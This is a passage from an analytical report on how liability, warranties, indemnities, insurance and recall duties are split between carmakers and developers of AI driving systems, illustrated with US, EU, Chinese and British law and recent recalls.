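A supplier of a sound part is still liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. This exception comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow. Helping to redesign the car around the driving model would probably count as substantial participation. Building a part to the buyer's specification, or giving technical advice about it, does not count by itself.

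| Arrangement | Who is probably liable if the model is defective | Who is probably liable if only the integration is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier builds a part to the manufacturer's specification | Both | Manufacturer |
| Developer supplies a complete system and adapts it to the car | Both | Both |
| Both firms develop the system together | Both | Both |
| Developer refits vehicles and runs them itself | Developer | Developer, and the manufacturer if it took part |

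The Tempe crash belongs in the last row. Volvo was in effect Uber's supplier, but it had enabled Uber to design the test car so that Volvo's own emergency braking switched off. The victim's family might have argued that this was substantial participation. No court decided the question, because Uber settled with relatives of the victim within two weeks of the crash.

The exception discourages the joint work that alliances most need. A developer that sends engineers to check the brakes in each car may become liable for integration, so its lawyers could reasonably advise it to deliver only the software. Two things weaken this incentive: the developer remains liable for defects in the model, and a manufacturer that needs help can refuse to buy from a developer that won't give it. Courts could reduce the problem further by treating a developer's safety checks as evidence of care when they divide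 the loss.

### China's courts and the Level 2 driver

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes in 2026 that covers car crashes. In 法治周末, the lawyer Tian Yongwei divides it into four parts. Ordinary traffic law comes first. The police assess each party's fault, and compulsory insurance pays before any commercial insurance, followed by the person responsible. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from its producer or seller without proving carelessness. If a defect combined with a Level 2 driver's fault, the victim can claim from both sides at once. A buyer misled about a car's abilities can also sue the producer or seller.

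For the combined case, the opinion refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each wrongdoer pays according to its own responsibility, or an equal share if a court cannot tell how much each contributed. If the court could not separate the effect of the phone from that of the faulty update, the driver and the company would owe the van driver $500,000 each. As in Florida, she could fail to collect part of this if the driver had no money, though Chinese drivers often have commercial insurance on top of the compulsory cover of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

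Under consumer law, a buyer misled by fraud can recover the price plus three times the price, or 1.2 million yuan on a car that cost 300,000. An advertisement that presents driver assistance as self-driving could therefore cost a company more than a minor injury would.

The opinion, as Tian quotes it, mentions the vehicle's producer and seller but not the developer. A victim might argue that the developer produced a defective product, the software, but Chinese law is less explicit about this than the EU directive. Huawei used to sell Aito cars through its own channels, so a victim could also try to claim from it as a seller, depending on who was party to the sale. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to pay and then seek recourse from the developer.

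Guiding case 271 is a separate ruling on the drunk driver who slept in the passenger seat. The court held that a person who activates a Level 2 system is still the driver, and it sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Chinese courts have to take guiding cases into account in similar disputes. But this was a criminal case in which the car stopped without hitting anyone, and it confirms that the driver has a duty without settling whether the manufacturer also has one. A former prosecutor in the same discussion says the driver gets the fine and the penalty points even if the system drives through a red light.

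### The same crash at Level 3

Now suppose the car was driving itself in the conditions its maker designed it for, and had not asked the man to take over. He was allowed to look at his phone, so he bears little fault, and the victim largely loses the part of the claim that was easiest to prove.

In the EU this makes little difference to her, since the car's insurer still pays. In Germany, the car's keeper remains liable without fault, and the statutory limit for injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million when automated driving causes them. Her claim against the companies becomes stronger, because people can expect more from a car that tells its driver not to watch the road. Under Article 10 of the EU directive, a court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage. Driving into a stationary van would probably count at Level 3. At Level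 2, the company could argue that spotting the van was partly the driver's job.

The American victim may be worse off. A jury would probably find a human who drove into a stopped van careless, but a driving model that hits one van in a million can still be a reasonable design. If the victim cannot prove a defect, she may get nothing from the companies, and the man in the driver's seat did nothing wrong. Robertson identifies harm without a defect as one of the gaps that leave victims with the cost. Two American scholars, William Widen and Philip Koopman, have proposed holding a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible for it. The victim would then have to show only that the car drove badly, which is usually much cheaper than proving that its software had a faulty design.

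In a Level 3 car, the driver may still be liable if he ignores a request to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after such a request before it starts to stop the car by itself. If the car crashes seven seconds after the request, a victim could blame both the system and the driver, and the outcome may depend on a log that one of the companies holds.

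In China, a draft revision of the road traffic law went to the national legislature for its first reading in August 2026. According to 法治周末, its chapter on automated vehicles defines automated driving and covers the vehicles' legal status, the conditions for driving them and who is responsible for violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes Beijing as inclined to move liability to the carmaker while a Level 3 system is active. Neither account mentions a separate liability for the developer.

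In 2021, an earlier proposal from the Ministry of Public Security suggested that after a crash the authorities should determine the responsibility of both the driver and the "automated driving system's development unit". Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the driver pays first, or the owner if the car has no driver, and can then recover the money from the producer or seller if the car was defective. The choice already matters because China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. The draft may still change before it becomes law, and rules on who is fined for a violation may not determine who compensates a victim.

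### Which company is "the system"?

In October 2026, Jin Yuzhi, the head of Huawei's Yinwang, told an industry conference that the driver bears safety responsibility in driver assistance and "the system" bears it in automated driving (Sina Auto, *华为靳玉志：自动驾驶对安全的要求更高*, 2026). This correctly describes who does the driving, but it is an incomplete answer for the woman in the van, because she cannot claim compensation from software.

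Florida's traffic law deems an engaged automated driving system to be the vehicle's operator, but a victim cannot collect damages from the system. She has to use product liability law to claim from a company responsible for it.

In the EU, "the system" would usually mean the manufacturer, plus the developer if the model was defective. In the United States, it could also mean a developer whose model was sound but who took part in the integration. Under the Chinese draft as Huang describes it, it would mean the carmaker. Yinwang's system is in the cars of 26 brands, so if those cars drove themselves, the brands would be liable to victims for software that Yinwang wrote. Jin's statement would mean much more if Yinwang promised to pay victims itself.

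Britain comes closest to naming one company, the authorised self-driving entity under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and able to keep the vehicle driving safely and legally. The person who would take over on request generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If the car drives itself badly, the regulator knows which company to investigate and fine.

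A British victim would first claim from the vehicle's insurer rather than from the entity. Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or work out which firm wrote the software. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

Naming one company as responsible makes it harder for two firms to blame each other, but it does not give that company control of the whole car. A named developer may be unable to change the brakes, and a named manufacturer may be unable to retrain the model. The British arrangement handles this fairly well because the victim's payment does not depend on choosing the right company. The insurer still needs access to the evidence and enough money to fight two large firms over it. An American victim at Level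 3 often has to obtain the evidence and fight the firms herself before she receives anything.

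## How the two firms split the bill

Once the manufacturer has compensated a victim, it will usually try to recover some of the money from the developer. The law may give it a right of recourse, but between two companies the contract often matters more. The contract may include warranties, which are promises about the product, and an indemnity. It may also limit what the developer can owe or require the developer to carry insurance.

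One public example, Ford's *Production Purchasing Global Terms and Conditions* (2021), covers software as well as parts. It is Ford's standard form, so a developer that supplies a complete driving system may have negotiated different terms.

### What the developer promises

According to Miller's *OEMs expanding suppliers responsibility for ordinary warranty claims*, carmakers' standard terms require parts to meet all specifications, be free from defects, comply with the law, be merchantable and be fit for their intended purpose. Merchantable roughly means good enough for the product's ordinary use. A warranty of fitness goes further and requires the product to work for the particular buyer's purpose.

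Soble, in *AV developers need new contracts to spread risk across supply chain*, warns that many supplier contracts rely on a warranty against defects in "materials or workmanship", and that this warranty may offer a carmaker little protection when the product is software. The phrase suits physical parts. If a radar has a cracked solder joint, for example, the buyer can prove the defect by comparing that radar with a good one.

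A driving model has no materials, and every car receives the same copy. The model might miss a stopped lorry in low sun because its training data contained few such scenes, yet the copy in the crashed car would be identical to the one the manufacturer tested and approved. The manufacturer could argue that choosing the data badly was poor workmanship. The developer would answer that its engineers followed normal practice and that any fault lies in the design, which this warranty does not cover. Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, lists flawed training data as a possible fault separate from defects in design and manufacturing.

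A promise to meet a specification is more useful because it concerns what the model does. But it covers only what the firms thought to specify, and for a learned model the specification is often a rate. If the developer promised that the model would miss at most 1 in 100 stopped vehicles, a single crash doesn't show a breach. The firms could test for one by replaying 1,000 similar scenes. A model that only just met the specification would miss 10 on average, but by chance it would miss 14 or more in about one test in seven, so 14 misses would be weak evidence of a breach. It would miss 20 or more in only about one test in 300, so 20 misses would be strong evidence.

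Richardson (2020), in *Structuring Contract Provisions for Risks Arising from Automated Driving Systems*, suggests that established suppliers should promise only to match the specification. He has found that parts for automated driving often reach these suppliers without full testing, so a broader promise would be risky. This advice is sensible for a supplier, but it leaves the manufacturer responsible for every failure the specification did not cover.

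Ford's terms include all of these warranties. They also cover defects in the supplier's design, even if Ford approved it, and require the product to be suitable for its place in the vehicle and for the conditions it can reasonably expect to meet. The choice of warranty can decide who pays:

| Fault | Materials or workmanship | Specification | Fitness for purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radar has a cracked solder joint | Breach | Breach, if it performs below specification | Breach |
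| The model misses lorries in low sun, which the specification does not mention | Probably no breach | No breach | Probably a breach |
| The model recognises vehicles at 80 metres as specified, but the car needs 93 | No breach | No breach | Disputed |

In the last case the developer would reply that the manufacturer had asked for 80 metres. Even so, a developer has a reason to ask about the brakes before it delivers the model if it has promised fitness, but not if it has promised only 80 metres.

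Dividing the work clearly does not solve this problem. For vehicles that a third company refits, Richardson proposes that the manufacturer be responsible for the base vehicle, the developer for the driving system and the refitter for the installation. All three could do their jobs properly and still produce a truck that detects obstacles too late to stop.

Warranties also expire. A supplier's warranty to Ford starts on delivery and normally ends when Ford's warranty to the car's buyer does, which in the United States is after three years or 36,000 miles for most of the car. A faulty update in the sixth year would probably fall outside it, and the manufacturer would then have to rely on the indemnity.

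### When an 80% indemnity pays 30%

Under Ford's indemnity, the supplier repays Ford the cost of claims for death, injury or other losses that result from a defect or alleged defect in the supplier's product. The only exception is costs due to Ford's "sole negligence". The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the 2021 version expressly added software and dropped Ford's earlier duty to try to agree on a fair division of litigation costs.

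That exception is very narrow. If a court blamed 60% of a $100 million loss on the car's brakes and 40% on the developer's model, Ford would not be solely negligent, and the clause, read literally, could make the developer repay the full $100 million. Under an indemnity proportional to fault, the developer would repay $40 million. The literal reading leaves Ford little financial reason to fix its brakes, as long as it can find some fault in the model and the developer can pay.

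A developer has good reason to ask for a cap on its liability. Mobileye shipped about 35.7 million systems in 2025 and had revenue of $1.9 billion, or roughly $53 per system. A single $100 million loss would equal its revenue from almost 1.9 million systems. A company that charges so little per car can't accept unlimited liability for the whole car without raising its prices sharply.

Suppose the two firms agree that the developer will repay 80% of any loss, up to $30 million. If crashes then cost the manufacturer $100 million, the developer's 80% share would be $80 million, but the cap limits its payment to $30 million. The manufacturer bears the other $70 million. If the developer has only $10 million in assets and insurance combined, it pays $10 million and the manufacturer bears $90 million.

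What the developer pays is the smallest of three amounts: 80% of the loss, the cap, and whatever money it has.

| Loss | 80% of the loss | Developer with ample money pays | Manufacturer then bears | Developer with $10 million pays | Manufacturer then bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $8 million | $8 million | $2 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| $37.5 million | $30 million | $30 million | $7.5 million | $10 million | $27.5 million |
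| $100 million | $80 million | $30 million | $70 million | $10 million | $90 million |

In the earlier example of double moral hazard, the best split gave the developer 80% of the loss. Here the developer bears that share only for losses up to $37.5 million and pays nothing toward the amount above that. The cap therefore weakens its incentive most for the worst failures, such as a bad update that reaches every car in one night. A cap of $80 million would restore the intended split for a $100 million loss, but only if the developer could pay it.

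Exclusions can shrink the payment further, because commercial contracts often exclude indirect losses, such as sales the manufacturer loses because of bad publicity. If lost sales made up $70 million of the $100 million, the indemnity would apply to only $30 million, and the developer would owe $24 million. Other exclusions can favour the manufacturer by lifting the cap. Many contracts do this for gross negligence and some for injuries, though it is worth little if the developer has no money to pay.

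A manufacturer should also ask how many other companies the developer has agreed to indemnify. If a developer has given 26 brands an indemnity capped at $30 million each, it has promised up to $780 million. If one fault in a shared model affects all 26 and the developer has only $10 million, an equal split would give each brand less than $400,000.

### Insurance behind the promise

The obvious remedy is to require the developer to buy insurance. In the example, the developer could cover the first part of any claim with its own $10 million and buy a policy for the next $20 million. The manufacturer would then recover the full $30 million, and the developer would still have its own money at stake. The policy has to pay even if the developer cannot fund its part, because otherwise the manufacturer could lose the insurance money as well.

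Soble and Richardson both suggest that firms name each other as additional insureds, so each is covered under the other's policy. This can help a manufacturer whose developer has gone bankrupt. But if both firms face claims from the same crash, they may have to share one $20 million limit, and the developer's legal costs might use up part of it first.

Such insurance may be hard to buy. Mobileye warns investors that its policies have large deductibles and broad exclusions, and that adequate cover for its more advanced systems may be partly or entirely unavailable. The warning comes from the part of its annual report where companies list almost anything that could go wrong, so it does not show that insurers have turned Mobileye down. But the concern is reasonable. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of a million human drivers will crash next year, but if one driving model runs a million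 cars, the insurer might pay nothing for years and then face hundreds of claims after a single update.

An insurer could also improve safety by inspecting the developer's tests and charging more if they are poor. That would give the developer a reason to do safety work before any crash, when an indemnity is easiest to ignore. This only works if the insurer has engineers who can judge a driving model, and the manufacturer may have trouble finding them too.

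### Who gets to write the terms

Economists might expect two large companies to agree on efficient terms, because a powerful buyer could demand a lower price instead of insisting on a clause that costs the supplier more than it benefits the buyer. *Boilerplate and Economic Power in Auto Manufacturing Contracts* (Ben-Shahar and White, 2005) tests this idea by comparing the standard forms that carmakers use to buy parts and interviewing people on both sides.

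Ben-Shahar and White found surprisingly little tailoring of terms to individual deals, even where it would have made the deal more valuable. In the 2007 version of their study, they wrote that purchases worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year involved almost no negotiation of the legal terms. The big carmakers' forms also differed greatly on important points. Since the carmakers were buying similar things, Ben-Shahar and White take these differences as a sign that some of the terms are inefficient.

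The differences are only suggestive, because carmakers also differ in how they design and test their cars. The lack of tailoring is stronger evidence. Ford's form shows how a carmaker can prevent tailoring. An exception binds Ford only if it is in writing and the chief procurement officer has approved it, so the engineer or buyer who deals with the supplier cannot grant one. A supplier accepts the terms by starting work, and the supplier's own terms do not apply. Ford can revise the form each year, and the new version applies when an order renews. This resembles a residual control right over the contract, because Ford can fill a gap by publishing a new clause.

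One of Ford's clauses fits a shared driving model especially badly. It lets a supplier use data from Ford's cars only to supply Ford, even if the supplier has made the data anonymous. The clips in the earlier example cost $3 million to collect. Under this clause they would be worth $1 million instead of $26 million, so nobody would have a reason to collect them. A developer with many customers would need an exception, and other brands' drivers would be safer if Ford granted it.

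The forms are still common. In 2002 a suppliers' association compared the terms of seven carmakers, according to The Auto Channel's *Dykema Gossett Attorney Teams with Original Equipment Suppliers Association*. Butzel's *Automotive OEM Terms & Conditions* advertises the 2026 edition of a similar comparison, which covers 16 carmakers, including newer companies such as Rivian and Lucid. Foley & Lardner's *Warranty and Pricing Disputes Between Suppliers and OEMs* still tells suppliers not to expect their own terms to apply.

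Carmakers may enforce these terms less harshly than the wording allows. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *Boilerplate*, describes other scholars' argument that companies write one-sided terms so that they can enforce them against customers who behave badly and forgive the rest. That argument is mainly about consumers, but Ford's form similarly allows Ford to reduce a supplier's bill after considering how well the supplier cooperated, how long the two have worked together and whether the supplier is in financial trouble. This rewards a developer that reports a fault early. But Ford has no obligation to reduce the bill, so a developer that does not trust Ford might still keep quiet.

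### Can a large developer refuse?

Large developers can probably resist some of these terms. Mobileye sells mostly to big parts suppliers, which build its chips and software into systems for carmakers. It has no signed agreements with its three largest customers, ZF, Valeo and Aptiv, which together provided 62% of its revenue in 2025. They order under Mobileye's own general terms. Mobileye's agreements also include disclaimers and limits on liability, though it warns that these may not protect it.

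A company between the AI developer and the carmaker can end up bearing much of a loss, even if it neither wrote the model nor designed the car. If it has promised the carmaker an unlimited indemnity but the developer has agreed to indemnify it for at most $30 million, a $100 million loss leaves it paying $70 million.

Mobileye still faces some demands from carmakers. It reports that they have held it responsible for repair and replacement costs, and it expects its potential liability to grow as more of them buy from it directly. It also depends heavily on them, since cars from eight manufacturers accounted for 82% of its revenue.

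Bargaining power can shift to a developer after it wins a contract, because the carmaker loses the ability to leave. Several developers compete for the contract at first. Once the carmaker has chosen one, according to Mobileye, integration takes one to three years, and the carmaker generally keeps the technology until it overhauls the vehicle model. Ben-Shahar and White found that carmakers' terms and bidding procedures prevented parts suppliers from exploiting such a position. Ford, for example, may end an order at any time for any reason, but its supplier may not. However, the right to end an order is a weak threat if no replacement will be ready for two years, so the finding about parts may not extend to driving software.

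Huawei probably has more bargaining power than Mobileye over many of its customers, because a small brand that buys a complete system could hardly threaten to write its own. But without the contracts, it is impossible to tell whether Huawei has used this power to limit its liability or only to charge more.

### Contracts for work nobody can specify yet

In *Contracting for Innovation* (2009), the legal scholars Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott give a more hopeful account of incomplete contracts. They accept that firms developing something new cannot describe the finished product in advance, but argue that the firms can describe how they will work together, including when they will exchange information, who will review progress and what happens if they disagree. One of their examples is an agreement between the drug company Warner-Lambert and the biotechnology firm Ligand, in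 which a joint committee oversaw research whose results neither company could predict.

As the partners work together, each learns how capable and trustworthy the other is. Each also becomes harder to replace, because a new partner would have to learn everything from the beginning. Gilson, Sabel and Scott argue that this discourages each side from exploiting the other. The formal contract supports this by requiring regular reviews and sending disputes to senior managers. A court only has to enforce the duty to take part in these steps, which is much easier than deciding what a good driving model should have done.

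For a driving system, the process might look like this:

1. The developer shows in simulation that the model recognises stopped vehicles at the agreed distance.
2. Engineers from both firms measure the complete stopping distance in each type of car.
3. The firms release the function to a small number of cars and review every emergency stop together.
4. Both firms approve the wider release, or send the dispute to their chief engineers while the function stays off.

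The contract does not have to mention 93 metres. The joint measurement in the second step would reveal the problem.

Milestone payments can also reduce hold-up. The firms could divide the earlier fix, which costs $6 million and is worth $10 million, into three stages that cost $2 million each. If the manufacturer pays $2.5 million after each stage, the developer earns $1.5 million in total and the manufacturer gains $2.5 million. The developer never has more than $2 million at risk, and the manufacturer can stop after the first stage if the idea is not working.

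Joint reviews are a good answer to the claim that firms cannot contract for safety work they can't yet describe. Like joint teams, they also reduce moral hazard. They work less well if one side does not understand what it is reviewing. For example, a manufacturer with three software engineers can attend every meeting and still approve whatever the developer proposes.

Such agreements also have to last as long as the cars do. A development committee may disband soon after launch, and the partners' incentive to treat each other well then depends on whether they expect to work together again. Bernstein (2016), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, argues that networks of closely connected firms can help enforce contracts. An established parts supplier that cheats one carmaker may face complaints from several others. A start-up with one customer has fewer such connections, so its partner probably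 needs stronger formal protection.

An American developer may still avoid joint work for fear of becoming liable for the integration. A manufacturer that wants its help could offer its own indemnity, covering claims the developer faces only because its engineers checked the brakes. This would cost the manufacturer little, since it would probably be liable for brake failures anyway.

### What carmakers promise their customers

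The Chinese carmakers' payments to owners who crash with driver assistance on add to the bill that a manufacturer and a developer may have to divide. Gasgoo describes three of these schemes:

| Carmaker | What triggers a payment | Cap | Does the owner's insurance pay first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng, 2025 terms | A qualifying crash with a covered function on, or for some functions within five seconds after it switches off | 1 million yuan | Yes, commercial insurance |
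| Avatr | A qualifying crash with navigation-assisted driving | 6 million yuan | Yes, compulsory and commercial insurance |
| BYD, announced in May 2026 | A crash that is the driver's fault during compliant use of city navigation, in cars with its God's Eye A or B system | None | No |

The order of payment matters as much as the cap. Suppose a crash causes 4 million yuan of losses that all three schemes would cover, and the owner has 2 million yuan of insurance. Under XPeng's scheme, the insurer would pay 2 million and XPeng 1 million, leaving 1 million uncovered. Avatr would pay the 2 million left after the insurance. BYD would pay all 4 million, and it promises that the crash will not raise the owner's commercial premium the following year.

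After a small crash, an owner may get almost nothing from a scheme that makes insurance pay first. One owner told Gasgoo that under his scheme, damage below 10,000 yuan had to be claimed on his own policy, and the scheme would add only 500 yuan. He also needed a police report for a minor scrape that involved no other car.

BYD's promise gives the company the best reason to prevent crashes, because it pays from the first yuan. It also gives owners a reason to report crashes the company might otherwise never hear about. The promise's weak point is its condition of "compliant use", which could exclude a driver who looked at a phone. XPeng charges 239 yuan a year for its scheme, so one maximum payment equals the annual fees of almost 4,200 owners. Insurers pay first, so XPeng may bear little of the cost of common, minor crashes, and other motorists may bear some of it through their premiums.

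Avatr's scheme is the most relevant to alliances because Huawei supplies Avatr's driving system. It is unclear whether Huawei contributes to the payments. If it does not, Avatr pays for failures in a model that only Huawei can retrain, and Huawei's main reason to prevent them is to protect its reputation.

Suppose instead that Huawei's Yinwang agreed to repay 80% of Avatr's payments. On a payment of 1 million yuan, Avatr would recover 800,000. But Avatr owns 10% of Yinwang, so it would indirectly bear 80,000 of that as a shareholder. Its real share would be 28% instead of 20%, before tax. Huawei would still have a much stronger reason to repair the model than if Avatr paid alone.

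## Who must recall a defective system, and who pays

A recall can cost much more than the crashes that prompted it, because the repair has to reach every vehicle with the same fault. A $200 repair costs $100 million across 500,000 cars, even if the fault has hurt nobody. An over-the-air update costs far less per car, but the firms still have to find the fault, retest the software and perhaps switch the system off in the meantime. US law is fairly clear about which firm must carry out a recall, but mostly leaves the two firms to settle who finally pays.

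### The steps of a US recall

A recall begins when someone notices a pattern in crash reports, complaints, warranty claims or data from the cars. Confirming a defect can take months. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) cites research on US car recalls from 1978 to 1998 in which the initial investigation took 140 days on average. A company that monitors its cars continuously can be much quicker.

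The company then has to decide whether the defect affects safety. If it decides that the defect does, it must tell NHTSA within five working days. Waymo, for example, decided on a recall on Friday 24 April 2026 and reported it the following Friday, the last day allowed (NHTSA, 2026). A company cannot put off the report by delaying the decision, because in NHTSA's view the five days also start when the company should have decided. In an alliance, the firm that has to decide may be waiting for the other firm's analysis.

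The report form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect and its cause, the maker of the faulty component, any other companies that bought that component, the sequence of events and the remedy. NHTSA publishes these reports.

Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. The owner pays nothing if the vehicle is less than 15 years old, but the developer's support contract may end long before the vehicle reaches that age. Honda's recall of 635,808 cars in November 2026 shows how slow a software repair can be. A fault in the power-steering software could switch off the steering assistance, and dealers have to reprogram each car, according to Claims Journal's *Honda Recalling 600,000 US Vehicles Over Steering Assist Software* (2026). That recall did not involve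 a driving model.

Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79% of vehicle recalls, according to NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026). But those recalls covered only 53% of recalled vehicles. They averaged about 22,000 vehicles each, while recalls whose remedy took six months to a year averaged about 118,000.

In the last step, the manufacturer tries to recover some of its costs from the supplier. Federal recall law does not set each company's share, so the result depends mainly on their contract, including any indemnity and any cap on what the supplier owes.

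### When a supplier has to report

Under the U.S. Code, a defect in original equipment counts as a defect in the vehicle, and the vehicle's manufacturer counts as the manufacturer of that equipment. Original equipment is whatever equipment was in the vehicle when its first buyer received it. So a manufacturer that sells cars with a developer's driving model must recall them if the model is defective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, the equipment's own maker is responsible only for replacement equipment.

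The supplier may still have to report the defect:

| Where the defective part is | Who must report | Who must provide the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Original equipment in one manufacturer's vehicles | Either firm, and one report counts for both | The vehicle manufacturer |
| Original equipment in several manufacturers' vehicles | The supplier and each vehicle manufacturer | Each vehicle manufacturer |
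| Replacement equipment | Its maker or the brand owner | Its maker |

NHTSA explained in a letter about a defective fan that the vehicle manufacturers would have to recall and repair it, and that the fan's maker would also have to file its own report if it had supplied more than one of those manufacturers.

This rule suits shared driving models well. If a developer supplied 26 brands in the United States and its model had a safety defect, NHTSA should receive 27 reports, one from each brand and one from the developer. The crash-reporting order, by contrast, usually requires only one report when two firms are responsible. The developer's defect report should also list the brands that bought the model, so a brand that had not noticed the fault would learn of it. But the developer must first recognise the fault as a safety defect, and it may not have the crash data to do so.

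Updates are harder to place in these categories. A faulty update that a developer sends three years after the sale was not in the car when the first buyer received it. The U.S. Code also counts a part sold for the "replacement or improvement" of a system as equipment, so a lawyer could argue that the update is replacement equipment and that the developer has to recall it. Manufacturers have generally treated faulty updates as defects in their vehicles instead. This is simpler for owners, but the manufacturer responsible for the recall may not be able to write the repair.

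China also puts the main duty on the company that produces the car. Parts makers must tell the market regulator and the carmaker about possible defects they learn of. Since 2020, a carmaker that repairs a defect with an over-the-air update has had to file the update as a recall. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars for an over-the-air update because their motorway driver assistance could handle some unusual situations badly. Xiaomi sells both the car and the assistance system under its own name.

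In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 requires a manufacturer to act immediately and inform the approval authority if its vehicle poses a serious risk. A supplier has the same duty for a component that has its own approval. Driving software usually comes under the vehicle's approval, so the duty normally falls on the carmaker, as it does in the United States.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo files its recalls as an equipment maker, although its driving system is in cars that other companies built. It buys the cars and installs the system itself, so the system is probably not original equipment under US law. Waymo's fifth-generation system drives Jaguar I-PACEs, but Waymo does not mention Jaguar in its recall reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones.

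| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software, first released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Could drive on before a school bus had finished its stop | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
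| June 2026 | 3,871 | Could drive into freeway construction zones | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could enter closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a software repair is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the filing |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the school buses, gives the clearest account of a cause. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature did not cause the problem with school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions sometimes led the system to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

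The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company had updated every affected car by 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, after the repair was complete. Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions. In an alliance, the developer would have needed the manufacturer's recordings to find the cause, and probably the manufacturer's approval to send the repair.

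Waymo's quick repair of the school-bus fault seems not to have removed every cause. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The rate of incidents could still have fallen a lot, since nearly a year had passed after the repair, compared with about two months between the faulty software's wide release and the repair.

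According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway problem also occurred again in April 2026, when six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May, when seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June.

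Another eight cases followed between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a software update on 6 November meant to keep the cars away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 cases (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), but it filed a second freeway recall and has kept its cars off freeways since.

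Waymo wrote the software, owned every car and held all the data, so a gap in a contract cannot explain why these repairs were incomplete. But being the only company involved let Waymo stop its cars quickly, because it had no owners to notify and no partner to ask. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its whole fleet on 20 April 2026, the same day one empty car drove into floodwater.

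### Recalls that manufacturers file

No US recall report from 2026 seems to name an outside developer's trained driving model as the defective component. Such models may have had few safety defects, or manufacturers may not have traced failures to them. There has also been little opportunity for such a recall, because few cars in the United States use a complete driving system from an outside developer.

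The closest comparison is a driver-assistance recall that Ford filed for its own component. Claims Journal reports that Ford recalled 254,640 SUVs in March 2026 because a module that processes camera images could reset unexpectedly. A reset could switch off the rear-view image, lane keeping and the system that helps avoid collisions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165*, the module could become overloaded when it tracked many moving vehicles and pedestrians at once. The assistance could therefore fail in busy traffic, when a driver might need it. Ford's remedy was a software update, delivered over the air or at a dealer.

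The report lists Ford as the component's maker. If an outside developer had supplied the module only to Ford, Ford would still have had to carry out the recall, and its report would have counted for both firms. The component field would have listed the developer's name and address.

A smaller recall illustrates an integration failure. International Motors recalled 204 trucks in February 2026 because their brakes might not engage with adaptive cruise control or hill-hold assistance, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Brakes may fail to activate with adaptive cruise control* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V084* (2026) traces the problem to diesel trucks with a stop-and-go version of the cruise control. The cruise control could presumably work correctly and still not stop the truck. Dealers are fixing the problem by reprogramming the brake controller.

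### How General Motors recovered $1.9 billion

The best precedent for splitting a very large recall bill is the battery recall of General Motors' (GM) electric Chevrolet Bolt. GM opened an investigation into fires in the car in August 2020. By November it had found 12 fire claims that might involve the battery and had confirmed five battery fires, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701*. GM recalled the cars before either it or its battery supplier, LG, knew the cause.

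GM and LG examined burned batteries for months. They found that a fire required both a torn anode tab and a folded separator, the layer that keeps the electrodes apart, in the same cell (Transport Topics' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs* describes both defects). GM then recalled the earlier cars a second time to replace defective battery modules, and extended the recall to newer cars. The recalls covered about 140,000 cars, according to Green Car Reports.

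In October 2021, General Motors (2021) announced that LG's reimbursement would offset $1.9 billion, or 95%, of the $2.0 billion GM had charged to its accounts for the recalls. LG Energy Solution, which had made the cells, and LG Electronics, which had packaged them into modules, had to split LG's share. That month they announced charges of 620 billion and 480 billion won respectively. The total, about $920 million, is much less than $1.9 billion, perhaps because LG had set money aside earlier or counted replacement modules at production cost.

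LG probably had commercial reasons to settle too. It was building battery factories with GM, and the recall had delayed LG Energy Solution's stock-market listing. But the physical evidence must have helped. Both defects came from LG's own production, so GM did not have to show which mattered more.

### Why a trained model's failure is harder to attribute

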